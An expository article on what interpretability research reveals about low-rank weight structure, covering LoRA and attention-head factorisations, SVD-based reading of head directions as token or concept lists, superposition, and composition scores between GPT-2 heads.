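# What interpretability methods reveal about low-rank structure in neural network weights

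## How a narrow projection limits what a layer reads and writes

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers that define those steps. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results, which change with the input. Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its weights and activations. Much of this work involves running the network on many inputs and looking for patterns in the activations. The appeal of reading the weights directly is that a weight describes a connection in every context, including contexts nobody thought to test.

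Weight matrices are hard to interpret because they contain so many numbers. A single 12,288-by-12,288 weight matrix in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, holds about 151 million. But many matrices inside networks are products of two much thinner ones, and anything that passes through such a product has to fit into a short list of numbers. This restriction can be seen in the weights alone, without running the model. It is harder to say how much it helps someone understand the layer, and some of the difficulty comes from the algebra itself.

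A weight matrix W turns an input vector x, a list of numbers, into an output vector y = Wx. Each output number is a sum of the input numbers weighted by one row of W. For example, the row (0,1,1,0) applied to the input (2,1,1,5) gives 0·2 + 1·1 + 1·1 + 0·5 = 2. This sum is the dot product of the row and the input. For inputs of a given length, it is largest when the input points in the same direction as the row and zero when the two are perpendicular.

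Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer passes one long vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer applies a linear map to a rescaled copy of the stream to get its input, computes something, and adds the result back through another linear map. Researchers therefore say that layers "read from" and "write to" the stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while an attention head, which moves information between tokens, often works in 64 or 128.

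### The two factors of a low-rank map

Suppose the weight matrix is W = BA. The down-projection A maps the input x to r numbers, and the up-projection B maps those numbers to the output. The r numbers Ax are the bottleneck coordinates, which some papers call latents.

A layer with four inputs, four outputs and r = 2 is enough to see everything. Let A have the rows a₁ = (1,0,0,0) and a₂ = (0,1,1,0), and let B have the columns b₁ = (0,0,1,0) and b₂ = (1,0,0,1). For x = (2,1,1,5) the bottleneck coordinates are Ax = (2,2), and the output is 2b₁ + 2b₂ = (2,0,2,2). Written out for a general input, the layer computes

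y = (x₂ + x₃, 0, x₁, x₂ + x₃).

The fourth input number appears nowhere in this formula, and the second and third appear only as a sum. So moving the input along (0,0,0,1) doesn't change the layer's output, and neither does moving it along (0,1,−1,0), which raises the second number by as much as it lowers the third. For example, adding three times (0,1,−1,0) to x = (2,1,1,5) and subtracting five times (0,0,0,1) gives (2,4,−2,0), which produces the same output. In general, if Ax = Ax′, then BAx = BAx′, because B receives only the bottleneck coordinates. The set of directions that A sends to zero is its null space. When the columns of B are independent, as they are here, the whole product has the same null space.

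The layer's output is limited in a similar way. Every output is some multiple of b₁ plus some multiple of b₂, so it lies in the column space of B. No input makes this layer produce (0,1,0,0), or an output whose first and fourth numbers differ.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can carry from input to output. For a product BA, the rank can't exceed the inner dimension r. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often studied in this field, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head passes information through 64. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) points out that the head's combined matrices are therefore 768 by 768 but only of rank 64. Such a matrix ignores at least 704 independent input directions. The ignored information stays in the residual stream, where other heads and layers can still read it.

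Attention heads have this form by design, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) imposes it on a change to the weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower task, and full fine-tuning can change every weight. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) instead froze the original matrix W₀ and trained only an added product, called the adapter, so that the layer computes W₀x + (α/r)BAx, where α is a constant. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B.

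For a matrix with m rows and n columns, full fine-tuning trains mn numbers and LoRA with rank r trains mr + rn. In the four-dimensional example, both methods would train 16 numbers, so LoRA would save nothing. For a square matrix of side 12,288 and r = 4, LoRA trains 98,304 numbers instead of 151 million, a reduction by a factor of 1,536. Hu and colleagues applied rank-4 adapters to two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, which shrank the file needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

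LoRA makes a low-rank change to a model's weights, but the fine-tuned weights themselves generally still have full rank. Hu and colleagues note that ordinary weight matrices typically have full rank, and adding a low-rank product to one of them generally leaves it that way. They hypothesized that a low-rank change would be enough for adaptation, then supported this with experiments.

### Singular vectors, and which side reads

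The example matrix is a sum of two rank-one parts, b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ. A rank-one part baᵀ takes the dot product of the input with a and outputs b scaled by the result, so a is its read direction and b is its write direction.

There are many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. The singular value decomposition (SVD) selects one in which the read directions are perpendicular to each other, the write directions are perpendicular to each other, and all of them have length one. Each part then needs a separate strength, its singular value σ, and the parts run from strongest to weakest:

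W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In the example, σ₁ = 2, with v₁ = (0,1,1,0)/√2 and u₁ = (1,0,0,1)/√2, and σ₂ = 1, with v₂ = (1,0,0,0) and u₂ = (0,0,1,0). The other two singular values are zero. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so here it is 2. Keeping only the first few parts gives a simpler matrix, and no other matrix of that rank is closer to W in total squared error.

When x is a column vector and y = Wx, the right singular vectors of W (the v's) are the read directions and the left singular vectors (the u's) are the write directions. Several papers instead write activations as rows and compute y = xW. Their W is the transpose of the one above, and transposing UΣVᵀ gives VΣUᵀ, so the left singular vectors are the read directions and the right singular vectors are the write directions. Merullo and colleagues use this convention, which is why they locate a head's output along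 a right singular vector. The difference is only in notation, but a reader who doesn't convert the terms will mistake what a head responds to for what it produces.

### Coordinates that the weights do not fix

It would be convenient if each bottleneck coordinate were a unit of meaning, so that a researcher could take the first row of A, find out what inputs it responds to, and label it. For a purely linear bottleneck this fails. Let M be any invertible r-by-r matrix. Then

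BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA),

because M⁻¹M cancels in the middle. The new factors MA and BM⁻¹ give the same output for every input, yet the bottleneck coordinates are now MAx instead of Ax.

Take M with rows (1,1) and (0,1). The two versions of the example layer compare as follows.

| | Original factors | Factors after M |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the down-projection | (1,0,0,0) and (0,1,1,0) | (1,1,1,0) and (0,1,1,0) |
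| Columns of the up-projection | (0,0,1,0) and (1,0,0,1) | (0,0,1,0) and (1,0,−1,1) |
| Bottleneck coordinates for x = (2,1,1,5) | (2,2) | (4,2) |
| Output | (2,0,2,2) | (2,0,2,2) |
| Output with the first coordinate set to zero | (2,0,0,2) | (2,0,−2,2) |
| Output with the second coordinate set to zero | (0,0,2,0) | (0,0,4,0) |

The second coordinate has the same read direction and the same value, 2, in both versions, but its write direction differs. Deleting it therefore has a different effect in each version, even though both describe the same layer. This means that the result of ablation, a standard interpretability test in which a part is deleted to see what it does, depends here on how the layer is written down.

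The discrepancy has no upper limit. If M has rows (1,t) and (0,1), deleting the first coordinate removes b₁(a₁ + t·a₂)ᵀ from the matrix, and this term grows without bound as t increases. Kim (2026) proves a general version in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. Under the theorem's conditions, the change from deleting one labelled coordinate can have any size from the smallest non-zero singular value of BA upwards, even though BA before the deletion is always the same.

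The same freedom exists wherever two matrices act only through their product. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists three cases that matter in practice: LoRA and two pairs of matrices inside every attention head. Many language models encode word order by rotating some of the head's internal vectors according to token position. Kim notes that this rotation limits which changes are allowed for one of the two pairs, though plain rescaling is still allowed.

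Rescaling a model's weights can change which attention heads seem important, even when its predictions stay the same. Kim took trained models, multiplied one matrix of a pair by a constant and divided its partner by the same constant, and checked that predictions didn't change. Kim then ranked the attention heads by the size of their gradients, a common stand-in for importance. Over 66 audits of text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one in three. In the worst of 14 pruning tests, the procedure removed 22 heads from each of two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier, but four of the 22 differed. One pruned model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%. These rescalings were deliberate, and the eight public models Kim checked needed factors only between 0.837 and 1.077 to balance the paired matrices. Still, rankings changed under even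 the mildest rescalings tested, and some compression tools rescale weights in this way before researchers measure importance.

The weights determine the subspace that each factor spans. The rows of A and the rows of MA span the same plane, and *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that the projection onto the space each factor spans doesn't depend on the choice of M. In the example, projecting x onto the readable plane gives (2,1,1,0) with either set of rows. This is why *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) compares adapters through perpendicular bases for their subspaces rather than entry by entry. On that measure, the two down-projections in the table have a similarity of 1. Comparing only their first rows gives a cosine of 0.58, which would suggest that the two had learned rather different things.

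The SVD of the product BA is also safe, since it depends only on the product. *W2T* (Han et al., 2026) uses it to turn all equivalent factorisations of an adapter into one standard form. Two small ambiguities remain, because each pair of singular vectors u and v can flip sign together, and singular vectors with equal singular values can mix.

Although the SVD gives unique directions, they may not be the ones in which the network's computation makes sense. Suppose training had built the layer in the right-hand column of the table, with one useful detector for (1,1,1,0) and another for (0,1,1,0). Those detectors are not perpendicular. The SVD would still return (0,1,1,0)/√2 and (1,0,0,0), because the matrix is the same and the SVD returns only perpendicular directions. BA alone isn't enough to tell which directions make sense of the computation, so the evidence has to come from other layers,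 data, or interventions.

At rank one, M is a single non-zero number, so the read and write directions are fixed up to scale and sign, as Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*. They also warn that a well-defined direction can still respond to many unrelated things.

If a function between the two matrices sets negative numbers to zero, a general change of basis M no longer cancels, because the function acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues say that an activation has a privileged basis when something in the architecture encourages meaningful directions to line up with individual coordinates. This kind of function does that. The residual stream and the vectors inside attention heads have no such step, and one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches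 it, without altering the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that, in practice, individual coordinates of a trained residual stream have special significance. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each dimension. Something similar might happen to the bottleneck coordinates of an adapter trained with Adam. If so, the raw coordinates would contain information about the training process, but the algebra above would still hold, and nobody could recover that information from the product BA.

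### Exact rank, approximate rank and the activations that occur

"Low-rank" has at least three meanings in this literature, and results about one don't transfer automatically to another.

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. An attention head or an adapter has a low exact rank by design, and training cannot raise it above r, the width of the narrow projection.

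Approximate low rank is a matter of degree. If the example layer gains two more rank-one parts of strength 0.01, which read the two directions it didn't read before and write outside the plane of b₁ and b₂, its singular values become 2, 1, 0.01 and 0.01. Its exact rank rises from two to four, although it behaves almost as before. The singular values of an approximately low-rank matrix drop off steeply, a pattern called a fast-falling spectrum. Measures of effective rank quantify this. A common one divides the singular values by their sum, takes the entropy of the resulting proportions, and raises e to that power. By this measure, the layer's effective rank rises only from about 1.89 to about 1.97.

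Summarising a whole matrix with one number leaves out much of its structure. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) computed the effective rank of fine-tuning updates and found that it was not enough to explain the differences in behaviour between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

A weight matrix defines what a layer could do with any input, but the network may only ever supply a few kinds. If every real input to the example layer had x₃ = −x₂, the second bottleneck coordinate would always be zero and the outputs would lie on a line, even though the matrix has rank two. Weak directions can also have large effects if the inputs along them are large. In the altered layer, an input of 5 along (0,0,0,1) moves the output by only 0.05, but an input of 500 moves it by 5, more than the strong parts contribute for x. Singular values measure output per unit of input, so discarding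 the small ones assumes that the activations along those directions aren't huge, which can't be checked from the spectrum.

Token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to each token before the first layer, are both weights and activations, so they show both kinds of concentration together. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with a wide residual stream, the embeddings' spectrum fell quickly, so the embeddings occupied a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. They suggest that this leaves most of the stream free for later layers.

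### More features than dimensions

Rank limits how many independent directions pass through a bottleneck, but it probably does not limit how many things the layer can represent.

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that a network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. A unit that responds to one describable property is monosemantic. Individual neurons mostly aren't monosemantic, because they tend to help represent several unrelated features. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular.

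Two bottleneck coordinates can hold three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart, along (1,0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the bottleneck vector's dot product with the first direction is 1, and its dot product with each of the other two is −½. A later step that sets negative numbers to zero removes these false readings. When the first two features are both active at strength 1, the dot product with each of their directions is ½ instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if features are rarely active at the same time.

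The pressure to pack features like this is considerable because a typical transformer layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all the layers share the one stream. Elhage and colleagues estimated that halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream and another 100 per dimension have yet to read from it. They expected activations compressed this way to be unusually hard to interpret.

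The overlap also affects the weights. Multiplying the matrices between two features gives a virtual weight, the direct effect of one feature on the other. In the example with three directions, a feature written along the first and a detector that reads along the second have a virtual weight of −½, whether or not that connection is useful to the network. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses the term interference weights for virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

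## Attention heads: reading singular vectors as words

Each attention head in GPT-2 small has four matrices. The query, key and value matrices each map the 768 numbers of the residual stream to 64, and the output matrix maps 64 numbers back to 768. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these matrices act only in pairs, so a head is easier to understand as two low-rank products. One determines where the head attends, and the other determines what it copies from there.

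### Two products in each head

Suppose a head is updating the vector r at one token and can draw on the vector s at an earlier token. It computes a query W_Q r and a key W_K s. The dot product of the two is the attention score:

(W_Q r)ᵀ(W_K s) = rᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)s.

The head computes this score for every token it can see, divides the scores by a constant, and applies softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. For each token s, it then multiplies W_O W_V s by that token's weight, and it adds the sum of the results to the residual stream at the position of r.

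The query-key product W_QᵀW_K and the output-value product W_O W_V each have a rank of at most 64. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head that helps the model answer "Mary" needs a query-key product that gives a high score to the position of "Mary" and an output-value product that turns the vector there into one that makes "Mary" a likely next word.

The SVD means something slightly different for each product. The output-value product takes one vector in and gives one out, so each of its rank-one parts has a read direction and a write direction. The query-key product takes in two vectors and gives a single number:

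rᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)s = σ₁(u₁·r)(v₁·s) + σ₂(u₂·r)(v₂·s) + …

The query-key matrix reads from token representations on both sides. Each of its singular components contributes a large attention score only if one direction is present in the query token and another is present in the key token.

The query-key product has low rank, so most directions in the query token don't affect its output. Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, notes that a query made up only of these directions scores zero with every key, so the head spreads its attention evenly. GPT-2 also adds constant bias vectors to its queries and keys. The query bias raises the scores of certain keys whatever the query is, so attention can still be uneven when the product contributes nothing.

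### From write directions to lists of words

The last matrix in a language model, the unembedding, compares the final residual-stream vector with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the resulting scores determine the model's prediction. Since the residual stream has the same dimensions throughout the network, a researcher can apply the unembedding to any vector that a head writes, including one computed from the weights alone.

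In 2022, two researchers used this to read the heads of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. Their method has four steps:

1. Multiply the output and value matrices of one head.
2. Take the SVD of the product.
3. Multiply each write direction by the unembedding, which gives a score for each of about 50,000 tokens.
4. List the highest-scoring tokens and look for a common theme.

They also listed the tokens for the reversed direction, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

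Some lists had clear themes. One head in layer 22 had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another mostly covered places, but also had a direction for computer operating systems. In a third, one direction had fire-related words at one end and ice-related words at the other. A head's strongest direction usually had no theme and listed the most common words in English. Some heads produced mainly punctuation or nothing recognisable. Random matrices produced no themes, so the themes come from training.

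The researchers estimated that 70–80% of the top 50 directions in later layers were highly interpretable. However, they counted systematically only in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that alternate with attention and process each token separately. They spent about six hours labelling 960 directions by hand, 40 for each MLP input matrix. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected directions that mixed several themes. Labelling 50 directions for every attention head would have meant 19,200 lists and taken about 100 hours, so the claim about heads is based on examples.

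The researchers also had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2. GPT-3 proposed a theme or reported none, and a second prompt checked the answer. By this count, 70–80% of directions were interpretable overall, with 40–50% in early layers and 80–90% in later ones. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and the researchers thought the check removed only some of this bias. Human labelers found directions of middling strength the most readable, while GPT-3 found about the same share readable at every strength.

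A readable list doesn't prove that the model uses the direction, so the researchers also tested the effect of deleting individual directions. Removing the "fire" direction from the output-value product made the model less likely to output "fire" after a prompt that called for it, and removing other directions from that head had a smaller effect. Removing the "ice" direction made "fire" more likely. This is better evidence than the lists, but it covers one head and one prompt, and the researchers found that deleting a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

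### Uneven replications

Molina applied the method to layers 0, 5 and 11 of GPT-2 small, matching both the read and write directions of each output-value product to tokens. No head in layer 0 had an interpretable pattern. One head in layer 5 did, and its directions concerned politics and chemistry. In layer 11, the last layer, nine of the twelve heads were interpretable. One dealt with jobs and industries, pairing "Dairy" with "USDA" and "engine" with "drivers". Others dealt with gender, places and people's names, and several with punctuation or fragments of words.

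Molina found some intelligible behavior in the early heads by passing common nouns directly through the products, without the SVD. At layer 0, one head's query-key product matched the query "time" with the keys "Show", "bed" and "Movie", and "life" with "pro" and "wild". These pairs suggest compounds such as "showtime" and "wildlife", so this head may attend to the preceding word. Most output-value products in layer 0 returned the noun they received. This may be copying, but Molina added each head's output to the original word vector before looking up the nearest tokens, so the noun could have survived even if the head contributed little.

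The SVD was less successful on query-key products. In layer 0, Molina found a few clear pairs, such as one linking "class" and "import" to "Python", but no head with a consistent theme. In the last layer, only the query-side directions had themes like those of the output-value products. The 2022 researchers also had little success with query-key products. They suggested that these products often deal with grammar and position. For example, a head may look for whatever followed an earlier copy of the current word, a rule that a list of words can't express.

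Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, chose heads without using the word lists. They first measured which heads in Llama 2-7B, a larger model from Meta, contributed most when the model processed computer code or non-English text. Then they applied the SVD to the heads' output-value products. One code head had a direction for Apple software, with tokens such as "iOS" and "Xcode", and another for Java. Heads active on non-English text wrote word fragments from several languages, or names such as "Sydney". Because what these heads write matches when they are active, the result is stronger evidence than a theme noticed after the fact. Still, the paper shows ten directions from four heads and doesn't report how many others lacked a theme.

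The common-word direction has a counterpart in image models. Brown applied SVD to VGG-16, an image classifier, and found that the top direction was systematically less interpretable than the rest. It tended to respond to something like fur or hair, which appears in many kinds of images. The direction a matrix amplifies most may well be one that serves many purposes.

### Why token lists favour late layers

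The unembedding is applied to the residual stream only after the last layer. A vector written in layer 2 first passes through many more layers, any of which may respond to it, so its token list describes only the direct effect it would have if it reached the end unchanged. For a vector written in the last layer, this is almost the whole effect.

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, compared directions' token scores with their effects on the predictions of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. They took write directions from the attention and MLP output matrices and computed each direction's token scores. Then they added the direction to the residual stream as the model ran and recorded how the model's predictions changed. They compared the two resulting rankings of tokens using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for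 unrelated ones.

| Layers | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

For early MLP directions, the token list was nearly useless for predicting what the direction did. Attention directions were more predictable in the middle of the network, though predictability didn't rise steadily with depth. A token list from an early layer is therefore weak evidence, whether it is tidy and suggests a meaning or is uninterpretable and suggests the direction has none.

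Manvi and Tajreen also found that the SVD of a whole matrix was a poor way to choose directions. They cut each matrix into blocks of input columns and took a separate SVD of each block. In layer 18, the attention directions from these blocks captured 38 percentage points more of the layer's output energy than random directions did, compared with 10 points more for directions from the whole-matrix SVD. The whole-matrix SVD is optimal for approximating the weights, but the directions it finds may carry little of the output on ordinary text. The comparison covers only one model and comes from a company promoting its own method. The company also reports that all 182 tested matrices passed, but this is weak evidence that the token lists are meaningful, because a correlation of 0.05 was enough to pass the steering test and the first six layers were exempt.

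### Concepts instead of tokens

CLIP models map images and text into one shared space, so that a photograph of a dog is close to the phrase "a dog". This lets researchers compare phrases with the directions that CLIP's image heads write. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *From Weights to Concepts* for the last four of the 24 layers in CLIP ViT-L/14. Each layer has 16 heads of rank 64, which gives 4,096 write directions. The method needs no images, but it relies on CLIP's trained text encoder and a large dictionary of concepts.

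Gentile and colleagues rebuilt each direction as a sum of a few phrases with positive weights. A sum can capture combinations that a list of the closest phrases would miss. For example, if a direction stands for a red apple and the dictionary has only "red" and "apple", neither phrase alone fully describes it. Their algorithm adds one phrase at a time, favouring phrases that match the part of the direction not yet explained, with a bonus for phrases similar to those already chosen. With five phrases per direction, one direction was described by shades of red, another by winter scenes, and another by things that come in pairs, including "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards".

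The coherence bonus makes the descriptions easier to read, but it weakens the test in which a language model rated how coherent each set of phrases was, because the algorithm had already selected for coherence. In a separate test, CLIP classified images almost as accurately after the last layer's write directions were replaced with versions rebuilt from the phrases. This supports the descriptions as approximations, though even 50 phrases couldn't reproduce every direction exactly.

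Editing the model is a more demanding test. The Waterbirds dataset contains images of birds against misleading backgrounds, such as a land bird over water. Gentile and colleagues had a language model pick out the directions whose phrases described backgrounds. They then set the singular values of those directions to zero. The worst-group column gives the accuracy for the combination of bird and background on which the model did worst.

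| Edit | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed, using TextSpan | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background directions removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The random edits slightly hurt performance, so the labels did identify something relevant. But TextSpan, an earlier method that labels whole heads from their activations on images, achieved most of the gain. Splitting the heads into singular vectors added a further 0.9 points overall and 2.6 points for the worst group.

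Other edits by Gentile and colleagues did much less. Strengthening task-related directions raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three classification datasets. The researchers also suppressed directions associated with nudity and violence so that CLIP would return safe content even for unsafe queries. For unsafe text queries, the success rate went from 29.3% to 29.5%, compared with 46.3% for a model trained for the purpose. Either much of the unsafe content passes through parts of the network the edit didn't touch, or the labels captured only a fraction of it.

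Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, apply the same idea to the MLPs of GPT-2 models. They pair each singular vector that detects an input pattern with a vector that affects the output, call the pair a detector-effector unit, and measure each unit's direct contribution to a prediction. The usual alternative is to train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Xue and Andrzejak report that their method is orders of magnitude faster than training such a model and stays faithful to the original weights. The speed is an advantage, but the faithfulness is less informative, because the full SVD reproduces any matrix exactly, whether or not its singular vectors are meaningful.

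### When a singular vector is a feature

All these studies assume that the network uses the perpendicular directions returned by the SVD. The earlier example of three features packed into a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows how this can fail. Label their directions as follows:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Suppose a layer has three mechanisms, each of which reads one of these directions and writes the same direction back. The layer's matrix is the sum of the three:

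f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ = 1.5 × the identity matrix.

The first diagonal entry is 1 + ¼ + ¼, the second is 0 + ¾ + ¾, and the off-diagonal terms cancel, so the matrix multiplies every vector in the plane by 1.5. Both singular values are 1.5, and any two perpendicular directions are a valid pair of singular vectors. A pair might include one of the three original directions by chance, but it can't include two because no two of them are perpendicular, and nothing in the matrix shows that there were three mechanisms.

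The problem remains when the mechanisms have unequal strengths. With strengths of 1.2, 1 and 0.8, the singular values become about 1.67 and 1.33, and the singular vectors are unique apart from their signs. One lies 15 degrees from f₁ and the other 15 degrees from the line through f₃, so both would look like good matches. The line through f₂, the second-strongest mechanism, lies 45 degrees from each. A researcher would find two plausible features and miss the third. An SVD cannot return more parts than the rank, which is one motivation for later methods that split weights into more pieces.

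Singular vectors can be unreliable even when their singular values are only nearly equal, as a commenter on the 2022 work pointed out. For example, the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 9.9) has singular vectors along the axes. Changing the two zeros to 0.1 rotates these vectors by about 32 degrees. If the second singular value were 5 instead of 9.9, the same change would rotate them by only about 1 degree. When two singular values are close, the plane spanned by their singular vectors is much more reliable than either vector.

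How much this matters for GPT-2 depends on how closely spaced its singular values are. The commenter read a published plot as showing that nearly all of one head's singular values were close to either 10 or 0, which would make most of its individual directions unstable. Another commenter objected that the plot's scale hid real differences, because the practically zero values beyond rank 64 squeezed the rest together. The researchers describe a roughly exponential decline up to rank 64, steeper at the start. That would make the first few directions fairly stable, but the others might be less so. If the values fell tenfold over 64 steps, neighbouring ones would differ by only about 4%.

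Singular vectors do match features under some conditions. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a small model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions. They added one attention head, which had to attend when the query token contained one chosen feature and the key token contained another. After training, the query-key product had a single large singular value. The corresponding query-side singular vector matched the first feature, and the key-side vector matched the second.

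Their theorem explains this case. If x is the feature the head needs to detect in the query and X is the matrix whose columns are all the query features, the query-side singular vector is proportional to (XXᵀ)⁻¹x. When the features are spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity, so the singular vector points exactly along x. Otherwise, it tilts away from x to reduce interference from other features. To estimate this tilt, Franco and colleagues used fixed features spread as unevenly as GPT-2's appear to be. The average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75.

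The match also held for 20 pairs of features in a larger model, because training moved the relevant features until they were nearly perpendicular. The three directions in the plane can't all be nearly perpendicular to one another, because a plane has only two dimensions. The researchers had also given each pair a different target strength, which kept the singular values distinct. When they gave a head more relevant features than it had dimensions, some features shared directions, though most singular vectors still matched a single feature. So whether real heads resemble this small model depends on how many features each head handles, which nobody knows.

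Franco and colleagues couldn't compare singular vectors with known features in real language models, so they tested the idea indirectly. If a head's singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few singular vectors should account for most of its attention score. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, a small model with saved copies from throughout its training, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the Pythia heads they examined, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reach the score of the attended token relative to the others. This count may make the score look more concentrated than it is, because a few positive terms can reach the total while many smaller ones cancel out. By a separate measure, the contributions became more concentrated during training, and this effect disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular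 vectors while keeping the singular values. The particular directions therefore matter, though it's uncertain whether each is one feature.

*Talking Heads* treats singular vectors as channels between heads. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports that different directions within a single head serve different functions. In head 6 of layer 9, for example, one direction separates meanings, another marks important entities, and a third handles the start of a sequence.

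On these sentences, the largest contributions to a Pythia head's attention often came from singular vectors with some of the smallest singular values. This also counts against inspecting the strongest directions first, as much of this work does, because a list of the top few would have left those vectors out.

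## Channels between attention heads in GPT-2

An attention head adds a vector to the residual stream, and a head in a later layer applies its own matrices to the stream. No matrix connects the two heads directly, so a signal passes between them only if the earlier head's write directions overlap the later head's read directions.

The signal can affect the later head in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues named after the matrix that receives it. In query composition, the earlier head writes to the attending token, which changes where the later head attends. In key composition, the earlier head writes to a token that the later head might attend to, which changes how much attention that token receives. In value composition, the earlier head changes what the later head copies.

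### Measuring the overlap

Let W₁ be the output-value product of the earlier head, and let W₂ be the matrix of the later head that reads the result. Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score to measure how much of what W₁ writes W₂ can read:

‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. For value composition, W₂ is the later head's output-value product. For key composition, W₂ is the later head's query-key product, and for query composition, it is the transpose of that product. The score ranges from 0, when there is no overlap, to 1. If both matrices have rank one, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the write direction and the read direction.

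The SVD shows what the score means for larger matrices. Suppose W₁ has write directions uᵢ with singular values σᵢ, and W₂ has read directions qⱼ with singular values τⱼ. The squared score is then

Σ σᵢ²τⱼ²(qⱼ·uᵢ)² / Σ σᵢ²τⱼ²,

where both sums run over every pair of directions. This is a weighted average of squared cosines. Two heads in GPT-2 small have 64 × 64 = 4,096 such pairs, so a channel that uses only one of them barely affects the average.

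A small example shows how the average can mislead. Suppose a later head in a four-dimensional stream reads (0,0,1,0) with strength 3 and (0,1,0,0) with strength 1. Head P writes (1,0,0,0) with strength 3 and (0,1,0,0) with strength 1, so its weak part writes in exactly the direction that the later head's weak part reads. Head Q writes roughly (0.98,0,0.2,0) with strength 3 and (0,0,0,1) with strength 1. It has no clean channel, but its strong part has a small component along the later head's strong read direction.

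| Composition score with the later head | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|
| Whole matrices | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Best single part of the earlier head, whole later head | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Best pair of single parts | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The whole-matrix score ranks Q above P, even though only P has a perfectly matched pair.

The problem is worse at GPT-2's scale. If two heads each had 64 equally strong parts pointing in random directions, their composition score would be about 0.036. Making one pair of parts match perfectly would raise it only to 0.039. But the matched write part alone would score 0.125 with the whole later head, more than three times a random part's score. The directions in real heads aren't random, and incidental overlaps could easily hide a difference of 0.003. Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads known to interact in GPT-2 small didn't reliably have higher whole-matrix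 scores than random pairs.

### A channel that says which name to avoid

Merullo and colleagues studied heads whose roles were already known. In 2022, Wang and colleagues had worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, in which "John" appears twice and the answer is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object. The main steps involve three types of head, numbered by layer and then by position in the layer:

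1. Duplicate-token heads, such as 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the name as repeated.
2. Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) pick up this mark and write a signal at the end of the prompt.
3. Mover heads, such as 9.9, attend to a name and copy it to the output. The inhibition signal makes them attend less to "John".

Merullo and colleagues used the SVD to split the matrices of the earlier heads into rank-one components and calculated a composition score for each. They number the components from zero, so 8.6.2 is the third component of head 8.6. Its score with mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for the components of head 8.6. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component each. Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two, which composed strongly with the inhibition heads. Starting from component 7.9.6, they could pick out many of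 the heads in the known circuit without running the model.

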